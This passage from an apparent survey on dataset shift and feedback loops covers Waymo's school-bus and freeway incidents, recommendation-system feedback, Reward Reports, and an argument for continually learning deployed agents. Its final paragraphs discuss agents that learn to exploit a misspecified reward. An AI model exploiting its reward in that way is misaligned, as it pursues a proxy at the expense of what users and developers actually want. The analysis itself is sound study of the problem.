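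The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report.

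These counts show that violations continued after the fix, but not whether the fix reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was probably longer. Waymo told the television station FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. According to the website Bot Mutiny, Waymo also says it has received no citations since March 2026. The regulators' documents do not give the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the fix, which is needed to judge the fix properly.

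### Whether dataset shift caused the violations

Waymo attributed the original fault to a software release that it deployed widely in mid-September 2025. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes treated a correctly stopped car as blocking the school bus and made the car drive on.

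The buses and their signals had not changed, so this was not dataset shift in the ordinary sense. But the part of the software that controls when the car moves began to receive different predictions from another part, which may have been a shift inside the system. Waymo does not say whether it trained the first part on data or wrote its rules by hand.

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car's software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five cars with human drivers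 also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The software requested help, as Plaut recommends, but the help it received was wrong. It may have needed help because the signals were hard to recognise. Waymo and the school district had also collected data together on different light patterns and conditions, which would make sense if the cars had trouble recognising unfamiliar lights. Both are weak evidence of covariate shift, and NHTSA is still investigating what caused the violations after the fix.

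### Freeways and flooded roads

The next restrictions concerned freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 in California, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports repeated incidents in work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

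Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year. The state's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

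Dataset shift is a plausible cause here. Road works change the layout of a familiar road overnight, and any particular arrangement of cones and closed lanes may be rare in the training data. But the published accounts describe what the cars did without explaining why. An outdated map, a badly written rule or a failure to detect the cones could produce the same behaviour, and each would need a different fix.

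In a separate recall in 2026, NHTSA stated that Waymo's software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo did not yet have a permanent fix, but it updated its maps and tightened weather-related limits on where and when the cars could drive. A company can set such limits before it knows exactly why the software fails, just as it can have a classifier abstain.

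Waymo's overall safety record may be much better than these incidents suggest. The company told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. The cars could still make frequent errors around stopped school buses and freeway closures without changing the average much, because those situations account for a tiny share of all driving. The crash figure also excludes the school-bus violations in Waymo's recall report, because none of them led to a collision.

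If the cars are safer overall than human drivers, taking them off the road because of a rare fault could lead to more injuries. Restricting them only in the situations where they fail, as California did, keeps more of the benefit. Judging the school-bus problem fairly also requires knowing how often human drivers illegally pass buses. Waymo considered such figures before its recall but did not include them in its report.

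### Feedback in recommendation

Recommendation systems can change both the data they receive and the world that produces those data. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, divides this feedback into control, behavioural and exogenous types.

Control feedback occurs when a system follows a fixed rule and its actions affect the situations it responds to next. A thermostat measures the temperature, turns on the furnace and then measures the warmer room. A video app with a fixed policy chooses each video based on what the viewer just watched or skipped, and that choice affects what the viewer watches or skips next.

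Behavioural feedback changes the policy itself. A smart thermostat can adjust when it turns on the furnace based on how well its earlier timing worked. A video app can try different videos, measure how long people watch and recommend more of what they watch longest. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible if someone starts watching violent extremist videos and the app then learns to show that person nothing else.

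In exogenous feedback, the wider world adapts to the system. Smart thermostats may change what households consider comfortable and how much electricity a region uses. If an app promotes videos that people watch for longer, creators have a reason to make more videos based on outrage or conspiracy theories. The app then learns from a different supply of videos, even if its software has not changed.

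Exploration can reduce errors from behavioural feedback, but it helps much less with exogenous feedback. If creators have stopped making a certain kind of video, the app can't recommend it, and viewers' reactions to the remaining videos don't show how they would have responded to the missing ones.

The evidence about actual platforms is weaker than this account of how feedback works. Gilbert and colleagues cite reports that YouTube's recommendations radicalised viewers and affected politics in Brazil, but nobody can observe what would have happened there without the recommendations. They acknowledge this difficulty, asking whether political instability comes from the mere presence of conspiracy videos or from a platform's decision to maximise the wrong measure. Changing the measure would help only if that decision is the cause.

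Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose that developers publish Reward Reports, which state what a system optimises, which kinds of feedback the designers considered, why they chose this design and when they will review it. They explain that existing documents such as model cards mostly describe a model at one point in time, whereas a Reward Report would record each update and the assumptions behind it. They wrote example reports for a film recommender, a traffic-control system and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

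A Reward Report could make an error easier to trace, though it doesn't remove it. If watch time rises after an update, investigators could check whether the designers had expected this and what they had planned to do about it. The reports depend on developers knowing which effects to look for, and exogenous effects may appear years later and outside the company's data.

### Systems that never stop learning

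Most developers train a reinforcement learning policy, deploy it unchanged and retrain it when its performance has declined. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that many deployed agents should instead keep learning all the time. They identify four reasons why an agent's situation changes after deployment:

- its own actions change the environment, as when recommendations alter people's tastes
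- the environment changes by itself, through seasons, new regulations or worn machinery
- people change the goals they want the agent to pursue
- situations arise that its training did not include

The argument applies only to agents that cannot reach the best possible policy with the resources they have, but still receive a trustworthy reward after deployment. A robot whose joints slowly rust still has something to learn, unlike a program that has completely solved draughts. In the accompanying simulation of a rusting pendulum, a fixed policy failed as friction increased, while one that kept learning continued to perform well.

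The first commercial example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company updates the policy from users' reactions and has the data for the next version 1.5 to 2 hours after deploying the current one. This training reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the share that users accepted by 28%. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

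In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began using continual learning to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver to a new place and changes which matches are possible next. Lyft tested the system by alternating between policies and comparing the results, which gives better evidence of cause than a year-over-year comparison. The new system shortened waiting times and led to millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in additional revenue a year.

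These results show that continual learning can work at a large scale, but not how much of the gain came from training continuously, because Behdin and colleagues report no comparison with a frozen copy of either system or with one retrained every month. In the Perth hospital, retraining every three months was no better than every six. The best interval presumably depends on how fast conditions change, and the market for rides changes much faster than one hospital's patient population.

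Opponents object that a fixed policy is safer because developers can test it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. This is a good argument for updating, but it does not show that the agent should decide when and how to update. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a form of adaptation, though they consider it limited by what the human developers know.

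The more serious objection is that a company can measure a reward accurately and still be measuring the wrong thing. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a failing sensor can corrupt what an agent learns, and that an agent without a reward has nothing to learn from. They exclude such cases, but they count clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback. A programmer may accept code that contains a hidden bug, and Gilbert and colleagues note that people presumably do not use Twitter in order to spend as much time on it as possible.

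If the reward favours the wrong behaviour, an agent that keeps learning will get better at that behaviour and adapt to anything that would otherwise have interrupted it. A fixed policy trained on the same reward would also be wrong, but it would not keep finding new ways to exploit the reward. Continual learning is therefore better suited to matching riders with drivers at Lyft, where completed rides and waiting times are close to what both groups want, than to a hospital that counts only deaths and ignores the treatments that prevented others.
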